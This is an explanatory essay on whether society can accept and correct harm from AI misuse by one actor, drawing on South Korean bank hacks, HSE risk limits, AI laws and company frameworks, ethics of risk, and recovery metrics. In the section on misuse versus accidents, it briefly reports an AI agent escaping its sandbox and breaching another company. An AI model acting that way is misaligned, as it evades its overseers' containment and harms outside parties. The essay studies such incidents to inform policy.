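# Can society absorb and recover from AI misuse by a single actor?

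## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. Much of the work on it concerns prevention. Developers train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts, or keep their most capable models private. Prevention sometimes fails, and the question is then whether a society can keep the damage done by one person or small group within limits it accepts, and repair it afterwards. The answer depends largely on the kind of harm.

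Someone might use AI to steal bank records. South Korea probably had such a case in October 2026, when Shinhan Bank disclosed that an intruder had taken the details of about 25,000 customers. The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea's Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* reports that security experts thought the attackers had probably used AI agents. Attacks in the same few days hit six other financial firms and exposed more than 67,000 people in all, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The harm from such a theft is real but limited, because a bank holds a finite number of records, knows whose they are, and can warn those customers. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, a national regulator, saw no sign that the thieves had taken data they could use directly for unauthorised payments,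 though he warned that scam calls and texts might follow. South Korea had already been through far larger breaches, including one that hit more than 33 million accounts at the retailer Coupang.

Repair has not gone smoothly. Shinhan's president told a parliamentary audit on 19 October that the bank was planning full compensation for all 25,000. A week later, a bank representative said only that the bank was still discussing whether to pay anyone for the leak itself, as opposed to losses that followed from it (Sports Chosun, *Shinhan Bank chief Jung Sang-hyuk, who championed “internal controls,” faces grilling*, 2026). One lawmaker pointed out that customers would struggle to prove that a later fraud came from this leak. The stolen data also included 66 resident registration numbers, and nobody can take back a number once a thief has copied it, so the loss is at best largely repairable.

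Now suppose that someone uses AI to start an epidemic. This harm is self-spreading: it keeps growing after the attacker stops. Nobody can say at the outset how many people it will reach, and compensation does nothing for those it kills. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay from a US–China dialogue on AI and national security, finds biological weapons particularly concerning among the possible misuses, because an engineered pathogen could have global effects. (His cyber example is an attack on a bank or utility that destabilises a whole country's financial or energy system, so not every attack on a bank is as easy to contain as a theft of records.)

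### Misuse, accidents and systems that act on their own

A misuse actor is a person or small group who deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The actor may be a lone criminal or a group such as the seven people whom Seoul police accuse of using generative AI to help hack about 90 organisations (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*). Chan's list includes individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations, all of them outside the state.

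That leaves out people with privileged access, such as an employee of an AI company who can copy a model, or an official or executive who can order staff to use one for private ends. Refusals and account bans stop an anonymous customer, but may do nothing against someone who controls the system that issues them. Protection against insiders is also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that some developers had committed to securing their models against insider threats, while others had made no public security commitments.

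Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, where a system's mistake harms someone, and loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people running it. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software) and breached the AI company Hugging Face. That incident belongs under loss of control rather than malicious use, because no person had set out to attack Hugging Face.

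The distinction matters most for prevention. Criminal law and identity checks act on human intentions, so they can't stop a system from doing something its users never wanted. The distinction matters much less for recovery, because a hospital restores its files the same way whoever or whatever deleted them. It can also take time to learn what sort of attacker is responsible. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that a week after the attacks, police were still examining whether an individual or an organised group was behind them.

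### What AI changes for an attacker

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools already available. Chan describes two forms of it. AI can make an attacker's existing methods faster and larger in scale, and it can give people abilities they never had. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, measures uplift against the actor's baseline skills. The baseline matters because doubling an experienced hacker's output is very different from enabling a novice to do an expert's work.

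Uplift is therefore smaller than the total damage whenever the attacker could have done some of it without AI. The alleged ringleader in Seoul had worked in penetration testing (simulating attacks on systems to find their weaknesses), and he reportedly began using generative AI in earnest only in August 2026, about eleven months into the campaign. AI can account for only part of the group's theft of 8.2 million records, and it is unclear how large a part.

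How long a developer can limit uplift depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. Many developers keep the weights private and let customers send in requests, which allows the developer to monitor use and fix a fault for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the benefits of this: researchers with little money can study such models, developers can adapt them to languages that the big companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a motivated user will find another copy.

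In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that gap holds, keeping a dangerous capability private delays wider access to it by months. They also warn that total risk can rise even when every release looks acceptable judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

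Defenders get the same tools as attackers, and the offence-defence balance describes which side a given capability helps more. Software that finds security flaws helps both intruders who want to exploit them and engineers who want to patch them first. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that finds such flaws, reportedly foiled an attempted attack in 2025. In biosecurity, Bengio and colleagues cite one study which suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may widen it. So there is probably no single balance for AI as a whole. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on what to do when model safeguards fail, says that people who favour free release and people who favour restriction each believe their own policy reduces risk, and that their dispute is largely ideological because there is so little evidence.

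### Resilience

Resilience is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Bengio and colleagues sort protective measures by which of these four functions they serve. An attack on a computer network illustrates all four.

- **Resist:** make the shock less likely or less severe before it comes. A company asks for a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough.
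- **Absorb:** keep critical functions going during the shock. Engineers cut off the infected part of the network while backup systems carry the essential work.
- **Recover:** restore normal function. Staff rebuild the damaged systems from copies that they stored offline, without paying a ransom.
- **Adapt:** change the system so that the next shock does less. Victims report the incident to a body that can feed the lessons back to others.

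The Korean banks have begun to adapt, at least on paper. Shinhan plans to spend 115 billion won on information security in 2027, up from a budget of 40.6 billion in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026). But a budget is a weak sign of adaptation, because banks may not spend all of it. The four largest spent between 60 and 87 percent of their 2026 budgets, and KB Kookmin had 17 dedicated security specialists among 1,673 IT employees.

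The evidence for resilience measures in general is not much better. Bengio and colleagues rate some measures, such as response protocols for cyberattacks, as relatively mature, but found little concrete evidence on how well most work against AI harms. One sector's recovery can also depend on another's. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

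People also use the word "resilience" loosely. ITPro asked more than 50 experts what "AI resilience" means and got no agreed definition. A backup team took it to mean restoring what an AI agent had deleted, while a governance team took it to mean proof for regulators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same four verbs, with "identify" added before them. It also explains why resilience matters: frontier AI should be expected to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place.

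### Acceptable and correctable harm

A harm is acceptable if its size and likelihood fall within a limit, and if those who set the limit can justify their procedure to the people who bear the risk. It is correctable if people can detect it, stop it, repair or compensate the damage and make a repeat less likely, all before the next comparable harm arrives. Requiring both combines ideas from risk regulation, resilience research and the debate on AI misuse, but it is not an established norm or any regulator's official standard. A harm can meet one condition without meeting the other. A leak of 66 registration numbers is small, but nobody can undo it. The public would never have agreed to risk a week-long failure of the payment system, even though engineers might fully repair it.

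The case for relying on correction owes much to the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, learning from error how to bounce back. For example, forbidding the sale of a drug is anticipation, while a drug industry's ability to develop treatments for new diseases is resilience. Wildavsky's "resilience" is narrower than the term in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because he would mostly count measures that "resist" a shock in advance as anticipation.

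Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people learn by making mistakes, and that the harms that might happen are endless compared with those that have happened. He thought a society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need when something unexpected gets through. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, draws from it the rule that anticipation is preferable where people can predict well what is coming and know well what to do about it, and that resilience is generally preferable where either is missing.

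Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had offered a different test in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They wrote that where the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, we would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

The two tests give different answers for the epidemic. Nobody can predict who will try to start one, or when, so the rule in the 1988 book favors resilience. Under the 1978 test, it is about as clear a case for prevention as there could be. The choice matters less for stolen bank records, since a bank that guesses wrong can usually learn and try again. Wildavsky's letter does not quite settle the matter. In it, he concedes that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond, and he would guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils. But he then criticizes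 the prudent reader who wants to avoid the worst outcomes first, arguing that any estimate of risk already accounts for how bad they are.

Katzman (1988), reviewing Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, held that good risk management needs both prevention and resilience. He thought prevention is worthwhile for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, while a general capacity to respond may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. That leaves technologies that are both unfamiliar and capable of catastrophe to resilience, more or less by default. Short, another reviewer, thought the preference for resilience rested on assumptions that were questionable at best and dangerous at worst. Wildavsky held that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail, but Short stressed that this works only if one part's failure does not bring down its backups.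 A leak at one bank more or less meets that condition, but an epidemic does not, because every infected person endangers others, including the nurses and doctors needed for recovery.

Short also objected, on grounds of fairness, that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who got which. Shinhan's customers never agreed to bear a failure so that the banking system could learn from it. This is why the standard needs its first half, the limit that somebody must justify to the people exposed. Misuse adds a further difficulty because Wildavsky was writing mostly about errors, whereas an actor who misuses AI also learns by trial and error how to get past the defences.

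Marchant and Stevens divided the options more finely in 2017. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a paper on AI and jobs, summarises their scheme, which places risk analysis and precaution before the harm, and liability and resilience after it. A society can use all four, but it has to decide which to use for each kind of misuse, and that decision has a natural order. The society must first decide how much harm is acceptable, then ask whether people could correct a given harm, and how fast. Analysts can then estimate the worst plausible loss, meaning the largest loss one actor could credibly cause given the practical obstacles that remain. They also need to ask how many people might try and how often, because a society that can repair a certain loss once a decade may collapse if the same loss happens every month. These estimates show what means of recovery to build, such as offline backups, vaccine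 stockpiles and compensation funds. They also identify the misuse that no realistic recovery could handle, which governments and developers would have to prevent instead. The most disputed question is who should get access to the most capable systems, and it comes last because it depends on all the earlier answers.

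## Deciding how much harm is acceptable

Regulators of dangerous industries have long had to decide how much risk to allow. A chemical works beside a housing estate makes useful goods, but it could kill many of its neighbours and will never be perfectly safe. Powerful AI systems present a similar choice. Methods from industrial safety are therefore a natural starting point, although they are harder to apply to AI than one might hope. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates the risks that work poses to employees and the public, explained its approach in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

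### Tolerable risks

HSE divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", meaning about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life. Risks between the two are "tolerable", which HSE distinguishes from "acceptable". Society puts up with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, but not everyone would agree to bear it without reservation.

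Companies must keep tolerable risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company may stop adding precautions only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. For example, a company would probably still have to fit a valve that cost £1.2 million and prevented £1 million of expected harm (the figures are invented). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that critics have called the standard vague and blamed it for excessive caution and stifled innovation.

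HSE sets the top boundary for an individual's risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The bottom boundary is 1 in a million for both. Most British industries do far better than the top boundary requires. In 1999–2000, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work. But a low average does not by itself make a risk tolerable. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, below the bottom boundary. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants in danger.

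### Accidents that kill many people

Limits on individual risk can also miss a danger that grows with the number of people exposed. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death through technical failure. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, technical failures kill about one person a century. If it sells 10 million, they kill about 100 people a year, even though no individual's risk has changed.

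Regulators therefore look separately at accidents that kill many people at once. They plot the number of deaths, N, against the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A limit line on the graph shows the highest frequency they will tolerate for each N. HSE sets one point on such a line by regarding the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this figure on Canvey Island in the Thames, where industrial installations endangered people living nearby. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

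Setting a limit for larger accidents requires deciding how steeply the line falls from that point. The simplest choice is to make the allowed frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so an accident with 100 times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. This gives a straight line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. A slope of −2 expresses aversion to large accidents by requiring one with 100 times as many deaths to be 10,000 times rarer. The limit is (1/5,000) × (50/N)ᵃ, where N is the number of deaths and a is 1 for the gentler line and 2 for the steeper one.

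| Deaths in one accident | Limit with a slope of −1 | Limit with a slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 5,000 or more | 2 in a million a year | 2 in 100 million a year |

At 5,000 deaths, the choice of slope changes the limit by a factor of 100. Supporters of the steeper line argue that the public minds one disaster with 1,000 deaths more than 1,000 separate deaths. Opponents reply that the same number of people die either way, and that regulators need not copy the public's reaction. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Dutch policy on industrial and flood risks, the limits for industrial hazards give extra weight to deaths in large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences weight every death equally. A better argument than public dread for applying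 the steeper line to AI misuse is that a large enough attack also disables the hospitals and public services that recovery depends on, so the total loss may grow faster than the initial death toll.

Limit lines can also reject an activity that is safer overall than one they allow, because an activity fails if it crosses the line at any point. Suppose a plant has a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of killing exactly 50 people, and no other way of killing anyone. It fails because the limit at 50 deaths is 2 in 10,000, yet on average it kills one person every 67 years. A second plant whose risk exactly follows the gentler line from 1 death to 5,000 passes, although on average it kills one person every 11 years. A society could instead drop the lines and minimise expected harm, giving large disasters whatever extra weight it chooses.

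Regulators also disagree on the numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths, in which the acceptable frequency ranged from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year. Differences between the activities may account for some of that range, but a factor of 100,000 is hard to explain that way alone.

HSE calls its numbers guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns the British rules on major accident hazards, states that HSE's policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, which matter only because many people could die at once. HSE does let such risks influence its other decisions. Its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that judgements of gross disproportion should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

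### Why a limit for one site does not fit AI directly

HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. AI, which people use all over the world, is even less like an industrial installation than those cases are.

One problem is deciding what counts as a site. For HSE, a site is something like the chemical plants that one company controls in one place, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. If a country had 1,000 such sites, all exactly at the limit, it should expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every five years. Dutch engineers have proposed setting a limit for the whole country first and then dividing it among the sites. With 1,000 independent sites, each could have accidents only a thousandth as often as a lone site could.

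An AI model has no obvious equivalent of a site. If we treat each user as a site, and a model has 100 million users, a limit of 1 in 5,000 per user would permit 20,000 mass killings a year, which is absurd. If we treat the model as the site, the permitted total rises with each new model that companies release. The Dutch calculation also assumes that sites fail independently. A fire at one refinery doesn't usually spread to refineries elsewhere, but once someone finds a way round a model's safeguards, every user who learns of it can use it.

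American nuclear regulators assess the risk of mass deaths for people within 50 miles of a power plant. Koessler and colleagues think that for AI the area may need to be unlimited, since companies offer their services globally and a cyberattack can hit any connected system. They also point out that a limit on the harm in any 12 months would fit the business calendar but could leave out a biological weapon that took several years to develop.

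HSE's practice on new housing may apply better to AI. It is stricter about proposed homes near a hazardous plant than about existing ones, because refusing permission costs much less than making an existing site safer. Similarly, withholding a model's weights is easier than trying to deal with copies that nobody can recall. This suggests that the limit for releasing a new open-weight model should be stricter than the limit for one already in circulation.

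### What AI laws and company policies count as severe

Several laws and company policies now specify a level of harm from AI. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same figure. Developers can voluntarily follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Company policies include OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Companies revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

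| Document | Harm named | Likelihood | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature, 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | "Foreseeable and material"; no number | Large developers must publish a plan for managing the risk |
| RAISE Act, New York State Legislature, as amended in 2026 | The same | The same | Large developers must publish a plan; all covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
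| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Four kinds of systemic risk, among them cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons; no figures | No number | Each company sets its own acceptance criteria, and should proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| Preparedness Framework, OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No number | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
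| *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, first version, 2023 (since replaced) | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as examples | No number | Models that reach set capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe harm"; no figure | "Heightened risk"; no number | Models that reach set capabilities need mitigation |

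None of these documents states how often the harm may happen. HSE, California and New York all use a figure of about 50 people, but for different purposes. HSE sets a maximum frequency for 50 deaths, above which the risk is intolerable. California and New York use 50 casualties to define the risks that large developers must plan for, and they define large developers by computing power and revenue. The 50-casualty threshold doesn't imply that 49 deaths are acceptable, or that a developer must withhold a model that could kill 51. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but it sets no level of risk at which release becomes illegal.

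The American figures were once higher. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that New York first chose 100 or more. New York's legislators then amended the act to bring it closer to California's. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The legislators probably chose their final figure more to match California's rules than to reflect any estimate of how much harm New Yorkers would tolerate.

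The legal definitions also cover some kinds of misuse better than others. New York's definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, whoever asks for it, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A deadly attack on a hospital network might therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directed the AI system.

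Company policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that these are the most common way of deciding whether a risk from frontier AI is acceptable. They are practical because testing what a model can do is much easier than predicting how many people will misuse it. But a capability threshold does not specify how much risk the company has accepted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because the tolerance was only implicit in the capabilities listed. The evaluators wanted the company to state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

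The EU Code comes closest to a rule about acceptability, because it tells a company not to go ahead when the risk is unacceptable. But the company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable, which raises the question of whether it has any right to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf.

### Accepting a risk on other people's behalf

People accept much larger risks when they choose them. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal that adjusts the limit on individual risk for how voluntary the activity is and how much the person gains. It allows a mountaineer a 1 in 100 chance of death each year, but the limit is 1 in a million for someone who lives near a factory and gets nothing from it. A stranger killed in an AI-assisted attack is more like the factory's neighbour, unless they also benefited from the technology.

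Societies use representatives to decide how much risk is acceptable, because if everyone had to consent, a single refusal could block any technology. According to the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, a guide for the process industries, Parliament defines the British attitude to major industrial hazards, with advice from experts and consultation with those who may benefit or be harmed. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits for AI, and better incentives, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. But no parliament represents everyone whom a globally available model puts at risk, since a Kenyan, for example, can't vote for the legislators who regulate a Californian company.

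Even a legitimate decision-maker needs a principle for weighing one person's loss against another's gain. Suppose an AI system speeds up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year around the world, but also creates a 1 percent chance each year that someone will use it to kill 50,000 people. That risk amounts to 500 expected deaths a year, half the number of lives saved.

Someone who adds up welfare across everybody would accept this, other things being equal. HSE's criterion would forbid it. Even the gentler line allows an event with 50,000 deaths only once in 5 million years, so a 1 percent annual chance is 50,000 times too high. But if the risk is spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person's risk is 1 in 16 million a year, well inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. The regulator's judgment of the same system can therefore depend on whether it measures total welfare, the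 chance of a mass-casualty event or the risk to each person.

Contractualists object to adding up harms and benefits across people. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object only to what a principle does to an individual, so many small benefits cannot simply be summed to outweigh one person's death. This theory is hard to apply to risk. If we consider the complaint of whoever dies, we might have to forbid air travel, because someone will eventually die in a crash. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends considering each person's prospects beforehand instead. In the example, everyone has a 1 in 8 million chance of being saved and a 1 in 16 million chance of being killed each year, so nobody seems to have a complaint.

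That conclusion depends on the benefits being spread as widely as the risk. If the new medicines reach only the richest billion people, while the attack could strike anyone, the other 7 billion bear a risk and get nothing for it. They could reasonably reject the arrangement, even though the total number of lives saved is the same. Judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand also has a drawback that critics stress. It gives very little weight to a small chance of death for each of many people, even though some of them will almost certainly die.

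Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, proposed a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Exposing someone to risk is permissible only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving plausibly qualifies, since each driver endangers others but also gains from being allowed to drive. Whether AI qualifies depends on facts that a developer only partly controls, such as who can afford the system and which countries have the means to defend themselves.

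Hansson's test seems the most useful of these for AI misuse because it requires a regulator to consider who gains as well as how much. But it doesn't produce a number, which a regulator may need when deciding whether to approve or block a release. HSE combines the approaches by setting an upper limit on the risk to each individual, whatever the benefits to others, and mostly weighing costs against benefits below that limit.

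### Putting numbers on the risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI developers set explicit risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might require that releasing a system not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They argue that a developer accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, so it should state how much. Fixing the number in advance makes it harder to decide after testing that whatever risk was found is acceptable. Risk thresholds also let a developer compare dangers, because the harm from a cyberattack and from a pathogen can both be expressed as expected deaths. By contrast, two capability thresholds that look equally strict may allow very different amounts of harm.

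The limit could be applied directly, as in aviation, where American rules hold that a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend an indirect method. A regulator or company first sets the acceptable level of risk. Analysts then trace the routes from a model's abilities to actual harm, including how many people might try and what obstacles they would face. They estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and this becomes the capability threshold. Day to day, the company only has to test whether a model has reached that threshold.

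Someone also has to choose a baseline to compare the risk with. Where a danger such as cybercrime already exists, Koessler and colleagues would normally limit the marginal risk, meaning the risk a system adds. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5 percent increase in deaths from sharks. But companies can manipulate the baseline. If each company assumes that its rivals will soon release something equally dangerous, each can conclude that its own release adds almost no risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use inconsistent baselines.

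The main objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might want to attack. A company under pressure to release a model can exploit this uncertainty to produce a low estimate that looks more rigorous than it is.

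Koessler and colleagues accept most of this but reply that the estimates should inform decisions without settling them. A company might treat a high estimate as a reason to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests. Regulators could check the figures, or require companies to have different outside assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final number. A company that instead ignores likelihood and considers only whether a model could cause a disaster may impose restrictions that other obstacles make unnecessary.

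British nuclear regulators met a similar objection. In its document on the tolerability of nuclear risks, HSE recalled that many experts thought such figures too uncertain and too difficult for the public to understand. It published them anyway because it believed people ought to have an accurate account of the risks. This precedent is only partly relevant to AI misuse, because nuclear engineers could measure how often a pump or valve fails, whereas an attacker chooses when to attack and changes methods after failing.

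The reply is therefore much stronger for common harms than for rare disasters, where numerical limits are least reliable and a mistake would do the most damage. AI-assisted fraud happens often enough for analysts to check their forecasts against later cases and correct them. They can't do the same for an attack that kills 5,000 people. Under the steeper limit, such an attack should happen less than once in 50 million years, and analysts could never gather enough experience to tell whether an estimate that small is right or a thousand times too low.

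A regulator can still respond to that uncertainty by leaving a margin of safety. Koessler and colleagues suggest a wider margin where the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. A bank theft would need a smaller margin than an epidemic, provided the bank can reverse most of the damage.

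## Testing whether harm can be corrected

A regulator who wants a wider safety margin for irreversible harm must be able to tell which harms are irreversible. Many harms fall somewhere in between, so it helps to ask five narrower questions:

1. Will anyone notice the harm?
2. Can anyone stop it?
3. Can people get the damaged service working again?
4. Can somebody compensate the victims?
5. Can society make a repeat less likely?

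A harm can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, deepfake pornography (fake sexual images made with AI) spread in South Korean schools until a journalist, Ko Narin, exposed it. The government later investigated the messaging service Telegram's role, and South Korea banned possessing or viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes. The ban may deter some people from making more. But nobody can be sure that every copy is gone, and compensation can't restore the victims' privacy.

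Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 AI incidents in *What Comes After Harm?* to find out what people did afterwards, using a language model to classify most of the reports. About 54 percent of the incidents led to some acknowledgement, though a company's public denial counts as acknowledgement. About 47 percent led to an investigation or lawsuit. Only 15 percent led to a remedy, a category that includes fines, which generally go to regulators rather than victims. Victims received compensation in about 6 percent of incidents. Some reform followed 28 percent, most often a redesigned product or the removal of content.

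The true rate of compensation is probably higher than 6 percent, since the data come mainly from news reports and can miss private settlements. The rate for deliberate misuse may well be lower, because AI companies paid in 53 of the 65 incidents with compensation, and a company is much easier to find and sue than an anonymous attacker.

A harm is hard to notice when it is spread across many people. A fraudster who uses AI to take £50 from each of 100,000 people steals £5 million, yet no single theft would alarm a bank. EU rules partly deal with this by requiring financial firms to add together computer incidents that share a root cause when judging how serious they are. AI regulators are only starting to work on the problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that nobody had previously used real incidents to test the criteria for referring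 an AI incident to a higher authority.

Whether people can stop a harm depends partly on how well they can recover from stopping it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that officials are more likely to order an emergency shutdown of infrastructure if they know the damage from it will be manageable. The same applies to an attack by a person. A hospital that can work on paper for a week can disconnect its network at once, but one that can't must first weigh the damage from the attack against the damage from disconnecting.

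*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes assigning some of these jobs in advance. AI companies would decide before an emergency which events count as incidents, and would promptly notify a government agency when one occurred. The agency would contain the incident and then use what it learned to strengthen defences. Other institutions would still have to restore services and compensate victims.

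The table gives rough answers for four kinds of misuse. A particular attack could turn out better or worse.

| Harm | Will anyone notice? | Can anyone stop it? | Can people restore function? | Can victims get compensation? | Can society make a repeat less likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of bank records | Usually, sometimes late | The intrusion, but not the copying | Yes | For money lost, if they can prove the link | Yes, with better security |
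| Sexual deepfakes | Sometimes only when a victim finds them | Rarely in full | No, if the loss is privacy | In part | Somewhat, through laws and platform rules |
| Attack on a hospital's computers | Almost at once | Usually, by disconnecting them | Usually | For costs, but not for deaths | Yes, with better security |
| Engineered epidemic | Once enough people fall ill | Slowly and at great cost | Eventually | For costs, but not for deaths | In part |

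### Who recovers

If the hospital reopens two weeks after the attack with better security than before, its managers might reasonably say that they have corrected the harm. The family of a patient who died because the ambulance had to go elsewhere would disagree, since nothing can correct the harm to that patient, however well everyone else recovers.

Victims can also recover when an institution does not. If a cyberattack ruins a bank, deposit insurance may repay its customers in full even though the bank never reopens.

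Judging recovery only by humanity's long-run prospects ignores nearly everything that makes an epidemic bad. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but the world's population was larger a decade later. By that standard, a similar epidemic might count as a harm from which humanity recovers, but this is a poor reason to tolerate one.

A society can also restore its services quickly and still do itself lasting damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes judging recovery not only by speed but also by whether it preserves the continuity of government and humanity's "strategic optionality", roughly the range of futures still open to it. For example, a government might restore electricity within a week of an attack but use the emergency to suspend elections indefinitely, which could leave the country worse off for a generation.

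Anyone who claims that a harm can be corrected should specify for whom. Such claims are most useful when they are about services, money and institutions. Deaths must instead count toward the limit on acceptable harm, because no recovery plan can offset them.

### Measuring recovery

For services, engineers have a simple way to measure how much a disaster costs. Michel Bruneau and colleagues (2003) proposed it in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, a paper on earthquakes. They plot how well a system is working, from 0 to 100 percent, against time. The line drops when the earthquake strikes and climbs back as people make repairs. The loss is the area between that line and the 100 percent level:

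Loss = ∫ (100% − Q(t)) dt, from the time of the shock to the time of full recovery,

where Q(t) is the percentage of normal function at time t. If we measure time in days, the result is in function-days. Losing one function-day is equivalent to losing the whole service for a day.

If function returns at a steady rate, the area is a triangle, so the loss is half the initial drop multiplied by the recovery time. Compare two attacks on a hospital:

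- The first removes 40 percent of its function, and staff repair the damage in 10 days. The loss is ½ × 0.4 × 10 = 2 function-days.
- The second removes only 10 percent, but repairs take 60 days. The loss is ½ × 0.1 × 60 = 3 function-days.

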